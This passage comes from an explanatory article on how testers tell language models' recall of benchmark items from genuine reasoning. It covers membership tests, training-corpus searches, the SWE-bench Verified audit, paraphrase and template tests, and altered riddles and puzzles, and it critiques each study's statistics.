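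Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the models could apply the same rule to new names when the prompt supplied the fact. Models trained on 2,000 families could reach 95% accuracy on implied facts about people in the training data but stayed near 0% on new names. As the number of families grew to 200,000, accuracy on people from the training data fell below 5%, but the models could complete sentences about new people with more than 95% accuracy. An inference from a stored fact can therefore fail because the model can't retrieve the fact or because it has no general rule. Supplying the fact in the prompt helps to distinguish these causes.

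### Roles in invented scenes

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, tested whether models could identify the people in scenes they had memorised. The researchers had language models write 500 fictional facts, each involving at least three roles, and ten wordings of each fact. In the paper's example, a film director, Paxton, presents an idea to a producer, Helen, and an actor, Blake. They fine-tuned ten open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to complete each sentence from the first verb onwards.

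After five passes, the models reproduced 76% to 87% of the completions exactly. But they gave the exact answer only 10% to 24% of the time when they had to name who filled a role, for example by finishing a sentence that described the presentation to Helen and Blake and stopped just before the director's name. Adding 30% of these questions to the training data raised scores on the rest to only 16% to 31%.

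Ma and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface memorisation and can't reliably connect roles with people, but their training method allows a narrower explanation. They split each sentence at the first verb, so the prompt included "Film director Paxton presented" and the model never had to produce Paxton's name when completing that sentence. Coda-Forno and colleagues found 0% accuracy when models never had to predict the name they would later be asked for.

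Ma and colleagues reply that their ten wordings did not keep to a fixed order, so reversal alone cannot explain the failures. This is a fair point, since another wording might have put Paxton after the verb. But the overall scores combine names the models had been trained to produce with names they had not, and separate scores would show how much this mattered. The models also often added extra words, which exact matching penalised, but a more lenient score based on shared words was still only 0.21 to 0.41, compared with at least 0.95 for the memorised text. The gap is therefore real, but its cause is unclear.

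### Continuing a passage

With a real benchmark, the tester usually has a text and a model that may have seen it. The most direct check is to give the model the beginning of the text and compare its continuation with the original. In a common version, the model receives 32 tokens and must produce the next 32 exactly, choosing the most probable token each time. This requires the original text and the model's output, but not the model's token probabilities.

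The main source of false positives is predictable text. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage would still choose the right token half of the time. If the tokens were independent, it would match all 32 about once in four billion attempts. With a standard software licence or a simple numbered list, it might be right 99% of the time, and would then match all 32 in 72% of attempts. (Both rates are invented.)

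Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, examined this problem using Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They classified a matching continuation as a guess if most of it could be inferred from the opening, for example because it repeated an earlier pattern. A significant proportion of the matches were guesses. Guessed and recalled passages also produced different patterns in the models' attention weights, which record how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A tester can estimate how many matches to expect from guessing by running the same test on newly written passages of the same kind.

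False negatives are also common. An exact match fails if a single word differs, and a model may produce the stored text only after a longer opening or a different prompt. Developers may also have trained it not to recite long passages. As the biography experiments imply, a model can recall a fact reliably without being able to reproduce any particular passage that contains it.

### Estimating whether a text was in the training data

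Researchers use membership tests to estimate whether a model has seen a text, without making the model reproduce it. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability may be a sign of exposure. The simplest score is the average log probability of the text's $n$ tokens:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The tester classifies a text as seen if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Text made of common phrases scores highly even if the model has never seen it, so some methods try to correct for this. One of them, Zlib, compares the text's probability with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

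A standard measure of methods for detecting training text is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. The best methods reached only 0.68. At that AUC, if the scores of seen and unseen texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 16% of seen ones.

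The tests worked much better on curated mathematics questions than on mathematical text from the web. The eight more effective methods averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 0.57 on the web text. Repetition in the training data did not explain the difference. Membership tests may therefore be more useful for some benchmarks than their overall performance suggests, although Shi and colleagues showed this only for mathematics.

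Most of these methods need token probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide. Two methods that relied on prompting the model performed at chance. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes membership tests as markedly more effective on fine-tuned models than on pre-trained ones, but Shi and colleagues found no such advantage for OLMo 2 once they excluded the curated mathematics.

Whether a text counts as training data can itself be hard to define. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unseen text may overlap heavily with training text, while a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches it. The overlap can cause a false positive, and the edits can cause a false negative.

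### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its developers stopped collecting training text. If the model does much better on questions published before that date than on later ones, recall may be part of the reason. This comparison requires only the model's answers, a reliable cutoff date and two comparable sets of questions.

Comparable sets of seen and unseen text are hard to find because topics and vocabulary change over time. In several collections for evaluating membership tests, the two sets differ in this way. One collection treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as seen and text from after 2023 as unseen, so a method might succeed by detecting the text's age. Shi and colleagues measured how much mismatches can affect results by dropping their controls on date, quality and vocabulary. On mathematical web text, one method's AUC rose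 by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31 with the same models.

If a simple word-counting program can tell the earlier questions from the later ones without using the model's answers, the two sets differ in ways unrelated to training. Testing an older model can help show whether the later questions are harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores 85% on the earlier questions and 70% on the later ones, while an older model whose cutoff precedes both sets scores 60% and 50%. Recall can't explain the older model's gap, so 10 points of the new model's 15-point gap may also reflect harder questions.

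The comparison can also miss recall. A question written after the cutoff may repeat an old one, and developers may add newer text when they fine-tune the model. Both make supposedly new questions familiar to the model, which narrows the gap between its results on old and new questions.

### Searching the training data

With a public training corpus, researchers can search for the test directly. A common method divides a text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and measures what share of them occur in the corpus:

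$$\eta = \frac{\text{runs of 13 tokens found in the corpus}}{\text{all runs of 13 tokens in the text}}$$

Shi and colleagues accepted a text as unseen if its overlap with the corpus was below 20%, while an earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%. The texts they accepted still had an average overlap of about 5%, because quotations and stock phrases occur in many places. A match can also be misleading if the corpus contains the question but not the answer.

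Small edits can hide copied text from a check for matching runs of 13 tokens. A text of 100 tokens has 88 overlapping runs of that length, and changing every thirteenth token, seven in all, breaks every run. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly point out that deleting the exact question of where Lincoln was born from the corpus could leave a question about where he grew up, or a French or ungrammatical version of the original question.

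The main limitation is access to training data. Of the openly available models that Shi and colleagues considered, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 had public data for all three stages of training: pre-training, mid-training on more selective data, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning. Finding a text in the corpus also doesn't prove that the model can recall it. Dentan and colleagues cite evidence that a model must see a random sequence at least a few dozen times to memorise it.

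### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how contamination can combine with other flaws. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original human fixes are public.

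OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision and describes an audit that found two separate problems.

The first was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems in this way.

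In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered changes that the description had not requested, such as fixes for two other faults that the original programmer had corrected at the same time. These flaws lower a capable model's score, whether or not it has seen the problem before.

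The second problem was exposure during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced parts of the original fix or the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI did not report what share of the 500 problems were in each model's training data, and the 59.4% figure does not measure the extent of contamination.

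The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the solution. Gemini 3 Flash received a problem's identification number and reproduced the corrected code with its line numbers, which would be very hard to guess. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the program should not query a database when a username was missing. A competent programmer could have guessed much of the fix from that hint, though GPT-5.2 also reproduced a check for a missing password. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that the fix had removed, which is weaker evidence because those lines were already in the public code and the benchmark gives them to every model.

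The two faults can interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and linked it to about the right version of Django, the software involved. The model may have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark, but either way, stored information helped it meet an unfair requirement.

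OpenAI recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### From exposure to an individual answer

A benchmark can pass these checks and still be contaminated. Exact searches miss reworded and translated copies, and a model may reproduce stored text only when given the right prompt. A search may also cover only one stage of training. OLMo 2 was trained on GSM8K material during both mid-training and post-training, so a search limited to its pre-training data could have missed it. A clean result for one version of a model also does not carry over to the next.

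Evidence that a model was exposed to a solution does not show that it recalled the solution when answering. The model may not have stored it, or may have stored it but also be able to work out the problem. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but this overall advantage does not show which answers depended on exposure.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems it has seen and 80% of equally difficult problems it has not seen. Exposure then added about 10 correct solutions per 100 seen problems. The model might have recalled those 10 solutions and worked out the other 80, or it might have recalled all 90, including 80 it could have worked out without having seen them. Both cases produce the same scores, so a tester has to change the problems to distinguish them.

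## Rewording a question or changing its numbers

Invariance tests change a question's wording or numbers but keep the method of solution. They require only a model's answers, so outsiders can run them on commercial models. The main difficulties are writing an equivalent version of the question and distinguishing a real fall in accuracy from chance variation.

### Writing an equivalent question

Testers often have another language model write the paraphrases. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to paraphrase school mathematics problems in 11 languages, with instructions to keep every number, every constraint and the quantity asked for. A program then compared the numbers in each version and requested a new paraphrase if they differed. This check would catch a missing number but not a changed relation,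 since "five more apples than Ben" and "five fewer apples than Ben" contain the same number. The researchers therefore also had Gemini solve both versions, and its two answers agreed in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and the set of questions. This suggests that most of the paraphrases were solvable, although the same model both wrote and checked them.

An indirect reference describes something instead of naming it. A question about Abraham Lincoln might refer to "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation". The right answer stays the same, but the solver has to identify Lincoln first, so a fall in accuracy may come from the extra step.

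A template is a fixed text with gaps that a program fills. The train question from earlier would become "A [vehicle] leaves at [time] and arrives at [time]". The arrival would have to be later on the same day, because a journey past midnight is harder to work out. New numbers also change the right answer, so a template can expose a stored answer as well as stored wording.

### Scoring accuracy and consistency

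Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Consistency is the share of questions that get the same answer in every version. If the versions use different numbers, a question counts as consistent when the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. A model that subtracts 14:10 from 16:45 and gets 3 hours 35 minutes instead of 2 hours 35 minutes, however the question is phrased, has perfect consistency and zero accuracy on that question.

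Equal accuracy can also hide inconsistency. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings, the number it gets right in both could be anywhere from 60 to 80.

Some studies count a question as solved only if the model solves every version. Scores under this rule fall as testers add versions, even if the model's reliability stays the same. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version will solve all of them 81% of the time if there are two versions and 53% of the time if there are six. Scores based on different numbers of versions are not comparable.

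### When a fall of seven points may be noise

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after rewording, with these invented results:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 68 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 73%. The 83 questions in the other two cells, where nothing changed, carry no information about the direction of the effect. The McNemar test looks only at the 17 that changed. If rewording made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5:

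$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{17}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{17} = \frac{2 \times 9{,}402}{131{,}072} \approx 0.14$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the fall may be noise. The same seven-point fall would be much stronger evidence if the model had lost 7 questions and gained none, which gives a *p* of about 0.016. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a study reports only the two accuracies. With 400 questions in the original proportions (48 lost and 20 gained), *p* would be about 0.001.

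A *p* of 0.14 doesn't show that rewording is harmless either. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from a one-point gain to a 15-point fall. Such intervals rely on an approximation that suits large samples, and *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that they usually understate the uncertainty badly when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. The exact test avoids that approximation.

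### Exam questions in three forms

MMLU is a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 100 questions from six of these subjects and had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and an indirect-reference version of each. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

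The falls differed widely by subject. The last column of the table gives the share of questions in each subject's broad category that the researchers found online.

| Subject | Original | Indirect | Fall in points | Found online, whole category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 | 12.7% |
| Ethics | 61.5% | 41.6% | 19.8 | 10.3% |
| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 13.5 | 18.1% |
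| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 | 18.1% |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 | 18.1% |
| History | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 | 10.3% |

Reddy M and Karmakar's figures do not support their claim that the largest falls match the most exposed subjects. None of the six subjects is among the 15 most exposed that they list. Reddy M and Karmakar cite related subjects instead, such as accounting in place of law and philosophy in place of ethics. The humanities, the least exposed category, include both the smallest fall and one of the two largest. The web search also covered different questions from the ones GPT-4o reworded, so it could not show whether a model lost more on questions that were online.

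A few faulty rewordings could account for much of the effect. Judging by the scores, there were about 16 questions per subject, so the fall in law amounts to roughly three questions for the average model. The answer to a legal question often depends on a single detail, and the paper reports no human check that the reworded questions kept their original answers. If three rewordings changed the correct answer and all six models lost those marks as a result, the average law score would fall by almost 19 points.

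The reported averages are also inconsistent. Accuracy on the original questions is 61.5% when averaged over models and 66.0% when averaged over subjects, although both should be based on the same answers. The error is probably in the original scores of GPT-4o (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (52.9%), which correspond to 10 and 9 right answers out of 17, while every other model score corresponds to a whole number out of 96. If the subject scores are correct, the two models together got about 69% of the original questions right, and the average fall is 11.5 points, not 7.0. GPT-4o, which scored 59.4% on the indirect versions, would then probably also do worse when questions are reworded.

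DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model so close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so its fall of only 3.2 points doesn't show that it is robust. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it had memorised the gist of the questions without their exact words. A fault in how they collected its answers seems at least as likely, because in another of their tests it never supplied the exact missing word, while the other five models did so at least half the time.

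### Paraphrases paired with changed numbers

Liu and colleagues both paraphrased problems and changed one number in them, usually by 1 or 2. A paraphrase keeps the old answer, so a model that understands the problem should repeat it. The number change should make the old answer wrong, so a model that still gives it may be recalling it. Neither edit is enough by itself. For example, a model that answered at random would rarely repeat the old answer after a number change, just like a model that understands the problem, but it would fail the paraphrases.

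The researchers tested three open reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on MGSM, a set of 250 school problems in 11 languages. They wanted to know whether a model that answered correctly without writing out steps had worked out the answer internally or remembered it. For each model and language, they kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without written steps at least once in ten attempts. They then edited these questions and again allowed ten attempts, with and without written steps.

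| Model and language | Old answer after a number change, without steps | With steps | Right after a paraphrase, without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, English | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 32 billion, English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| 7 billion, Swahili | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| 32 billion, Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them. The paraphrase results make it unlikely that the larger models depended on the exact wording in English, but the figures for how often models gave the old answer are harder to interpret. About 10% of the number changes left the right answer unchanged, which accounts for perhaps half of the 32-billion model's 20% in English. A model also had ten chances to give the old answer, which may be close to the new one, so some matches could be arithmetic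 errors. The measure counts only matches with the old answer, so a model can avoid a match without finding the new answer.

The choice of questions affects the paraphrase results too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right on each attempt. It has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the question may well enter the test. The model would then have a 35% chance of failing all ten new attempts, even if the wording stayed the same. This may explain some of the 19% of English questions that the largest model lost without written steps. Putting the unchanged questions to the model ten more times would show how many. The test also included only questions the model had already got right at least once, so there were no gains to offset the losses, unlike in the example with 12 losses and 5 gains.

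### School mathematics from templates

The best-known template test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Conditions in the templates ensured, for instance, that answers were whole numbers. The researchers reviewed ten versions per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

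The results for some of the 25 models were:

| Model | 100 original questions | New versions, average | With an irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

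In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected to Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, but a score based on 100 questions is uncertain. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of the original 88% is about 3.2 points, so the fall of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions.

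However, they reject the objection's assumption that each answer is a draw with some probability of success. In their view, someone who has truly understood a question gets it right whatever the names are. They show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed version of a question it had solved, which is evidence of inconsistency even without a fall in average accuracy. But a model with a general but slightly unreliable method would be inconsistent too. Gemma's scores on the 50 sets of new questions had a reported spread of 3.0 points. If every answer had been an independent draw with a 79.1% chance of success, the spread would have been 4.1 points, so the variation alone is not a sign of anything unusual.

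The new versions also contained slightly larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma's answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a question takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, Gemma would make no calculation errors on 95.7% of the GSM8K questions and 93.4% of the new versions. Arithmetic could then explain about 2 of the 8 percentage points that Gemma lost.

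Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Recall of a stored solution does not explain this mistake, because the stored solution would not have contained the subtraction. The mistake looks more like fluency, since word problems rarely mention a number that the solution does not use. Some remarks could also be misread. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and a careful person might wonder whether to count the donated items.

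These results come from old models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still commonly refer to the original paper, but even in 2024 GPT-4o and o1-mini were, on average, no less accurate when the names and numbers changed. They did have difficulty with irrelevant remarks, but this is not evidence of how 2026 models behave.

### Language puzzles in disguised spelling

In a linguistics olympiad, school pupils receive a few sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out its rules. The puzzles test reasoning only if the solver doesn't already speak the language. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore took 82 puzzles from the UK competition and made up to six versions of each, replacing letters in the foreign text according to a different scheme each time.

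Replacing letters carelessly could remove the pattern a solver needs. For example, the Turkish ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, so a solver has to notice which vowels go together. For each puzzle, experts wrote replacement rules that kept such groups intact, and two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the new versions. The puzzles vary greatly in difficulty. For *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, four medallists estimated that the easiest would take 8 minutes and the hardest 75.

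The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled ones, at 0.48, and scored 0.29 when only its lowest-scoring version of each question counted. Its answers were inconsistent but far from random, since a model with an independent 48% chance of answering each of six versions correctly would get all six right about 1% of the time.

Khouja and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because unfamiliar spelling is harder to work with. They gave 172 people either the original or the respelled version of one of six easier puzzles. People did 5.7% worse on the respelled versions. On the same six puzzles, the reasoning models did 5.8% worse, and all the models together did 8.6% worse. So on easy puzzles, whatever makes the respelled versions harder for people can also explain the fall in the reasoning models' scores.

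Another possibility is that the respelled words break up into unhelpful tokens. The researchers made one model, Aya-23-35B, process the text letter by letter, and it did no better. But it solved at most 9% of the puzzles in any format, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

The researchers also tried five puzzles from 2025 that nobody had yet published online. Respelling these lowered accuracy by a similar amount, which memorised puzzles cannot explain. Five puzzles is a small sample, but other results also suggest that the models were drawing on knowledge of the languages. The average falls were largest for well-known languages such as Japanese, Finnish and Italian. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the respelled ones. It got some of the original ones right by translating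 directly from English into Welsh. Recalling Welsh is a useful ability, but not the one the puzzles were meant to measure.

### Familiar wording or a harder question

A real drop in a model's score after rewording may mean that the model relied on familiar wording, or that the new version is harder or ambiguous. The most direct check is to give both versions to people who have seen neither, as Khouja and colleagues did. If people also do worse on the new version, the rewording has made the question itself harder or less clear.

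Writing several paraphrases of each question also helps show why accuracy drops. If every model fails on one paraphrase but handles the other four, that paraphrase is probably flawed. If a model loses accuracy on all five, and only for questions it had probably seen, it more likely relied on the familiar wording of the original.

A tester can also reword new questions, which the model cannot have seen, using the same procedure as for the old ones. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 71% on the old questions and from 70% to 67% on the new ones. The three-point fall on the new questions is roughly the effect of harder wording. Reliance on familiar wording might explain the other six points of the fall on the old questions, provided that the two sets are otherwise alike and large enough for the difference to exceed the noise.

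If a model's score does not fall when a question is reworded, that is weak evidence of understanding, because its training data may contain the same fact or problem in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, trained a model on varied biographies of invented people. It would probably have passed most paraphrase tests, although it was only recalling facts.

Methods of solution raise the same problem. Anyone can generate thousands of problems from a template, and a model trained on them may handle new names and numbers well but little else. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems that each added one condition to an ordinary problem, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes of a phone call. The model became slightly better at other problems with one extra condition, but worse at problems with two.

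## Changing the correct answer and setting unfamiliar tasks

Unlike rewording, a sensitivity test changes a question slightly so that the old answer is no longer correct. In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has answered the original riddle instead of the changed one.

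### Riddles without the trick

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer became the right one. In their cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. He leaves on Sunday in the original and on Monday in the altered version. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so four people can have one each.

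Nine language models answered all 60 questions ten times, one question per conversation, and gave a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults answered six questions each on paper, three riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

| | Riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Across both kinds of question, the models got 67.9% right and the people 65.8%, so a combined score would have made them look alike. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% treated the question as if it still contained a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, but less consistently. They took the question literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles.

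A model may look for a trick because it remembers the answer to that riddle (recall) or because text that looks like a riddle usually continues with wordplay (fluency). To measure recall, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to reproducing 13 of the 30 riddles, and Qwen3.5 only one. The closer a model's continuation was to the original, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to answer the altered twin correctly. If a model would otherwise answer a question correctly half the time, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall corresponds to about a 59% chance of answering the riddle correctly and a 43% chance for its twin.

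The lower score on the twin is the better evidence of recall. A more capable model might both remember and solve more riddles, but greater ability shouldn't make it worse at plain questions. But word-for-word recall doesn't explain the whole drop. Qwen3.5 fell from 73.5% to 50.7% although it could recite only one riddle, so it had either stored answers without the exact wording or learned a general habit of giving trick answers to riddles.

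A model that has memorised a riddle can also notice that it has been changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%, the smallest fall among the nine models, while Claude's fell from 97.7% to 34.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used extended reasoning, although Fascendini and colleagues report that no model did. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, says that users can't turn off reasoning for either model, and the researchers used the default settings. Reasoning may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy still fell from 94.3% to 47.0%. Both models reason more when a request seems more complex, so they may have reasoned very little about such short questions.

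The comparison with people is not entirely fair to the models. One altered question describes a boat filled with people, adds that there is more than a single person on board, and asks how that is possible. People normally ask such a question only as a trick, so looking for one is a sensible guess. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the guess may be statistically rational but reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. However, the people saw both kinds of question in one sitting, so an early plain question would have warned them to expect more plain ones, whereas the models saw each question alone. Giving the models the same mixed sets of six would show how much the warning helps.

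The researchers discarded eight human answers because the participants already knew the riddles, but they kept every riddle that a model could recite. The 84.9% therefore reflects both solving and remembering, and the scores on altered riddles are better for comparing models with humans. Even those scores give some credit for recall, because the researchers accepted any logically valid answer. In the altered cowboy question, for example, they accepted an answer in which a horse called Sunday leaves on a Monday. Under stricter marking, the gap between the models' scores on the original and altered riddles was larger.

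### Easier versions of famous puzzles

Earlier studies tested reasoning models on similar material. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 well-known logic puzzles and made each one trivial with as few edits as possible. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

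The chameleons can't all become the same colour, because each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third. The difference between any two groups therefore either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were the same colour, the other two groups would be empty, so the difference between them would be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and changes of 3 can't bring any of them to zero. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon.

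OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered the easy version correctly but gave little justification. It set up the argument about multiples of 3, found that this no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that one was possible. Passing that check is necessary, but it doesn't prove that some series of meetings leads to a single colour. Marking only the final answer would not have revealed this gap.

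Malek and colleagues also had language models rewrite 64 of the easy versions in a new setting, then checked the results by hand. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams, but the logic stayed the same. These rewrites serve as the control, because a model that fails the easy puzzle for lack of reasoning ability should fail the rewrite as well, while a model misled by the resemblance to the famous puzzle should do better on the rewrite.

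| Model | 97 original puzzles | Easy versions | 64 originals | Easy versions | Easy, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models that took the last test did better on it than on the easy versions that resembled the originals. If resemblance made no difference, all nine scores would differ in the same direction only about once in 256 times. That figure treats the results as independent, which they aren't because the models answered the same 64 questions, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Human markers also found misplaced material from the original puzzle or its solution in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. In 22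 cases o1 answered wrongly and gave almost exactly the original solution, as we would expect if it were relying on recall.

The scores on the 97 puzzles and on the subset of 64 cannot come from the same run, marked the same way. OpenAI's o3 got 85 of the 97 originals right but only about 47 of the 64, which would leave 38 correct answers among the other 33 puzzles. It is safer to compare scores within the subset, where o3 did no worse on the easy versions than on the originals. The clearest example of a reasoning model misled by a famous puzzle is therefore o1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, not o3.

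In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) report a larger problem. They wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, of which o3 solved 59.7% and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. They attribute the difference to reasoning, but the two models also differ in training. Some of the puzzles are also doubtful. In one, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting its fur wet, and the solver must say whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog bald. The day is hot, so the intended answer is presumably that the dog is bald, but a careful solver might still hesitate. Some of o3's failures may be on other questions of this kind.

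Written reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) adapts the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, by making the rabbits permanently infertile. A model without reasoning answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model wrote that this reading was trivial and that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, then calculated the usual growth.

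Reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 thus did better on altered puzzles than most other models, but they still sometimes gave the original puzzle's answer. None of these studies tested the same model with reasoning on and off, which would be the cleanest way to measure the benefit. Testing a 2026 model this way on the 30 riddle pairs would take only 1,200 answers, with ten attempts per question with each setting.

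### Arithmetic in another base

Altered riddles depend on a particular text in the model's training data. A counterfactual task instead changes a rule that holds in nearly all of that data, so that the usual procedure gives a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues introduced such tasks for language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), including adding two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16.

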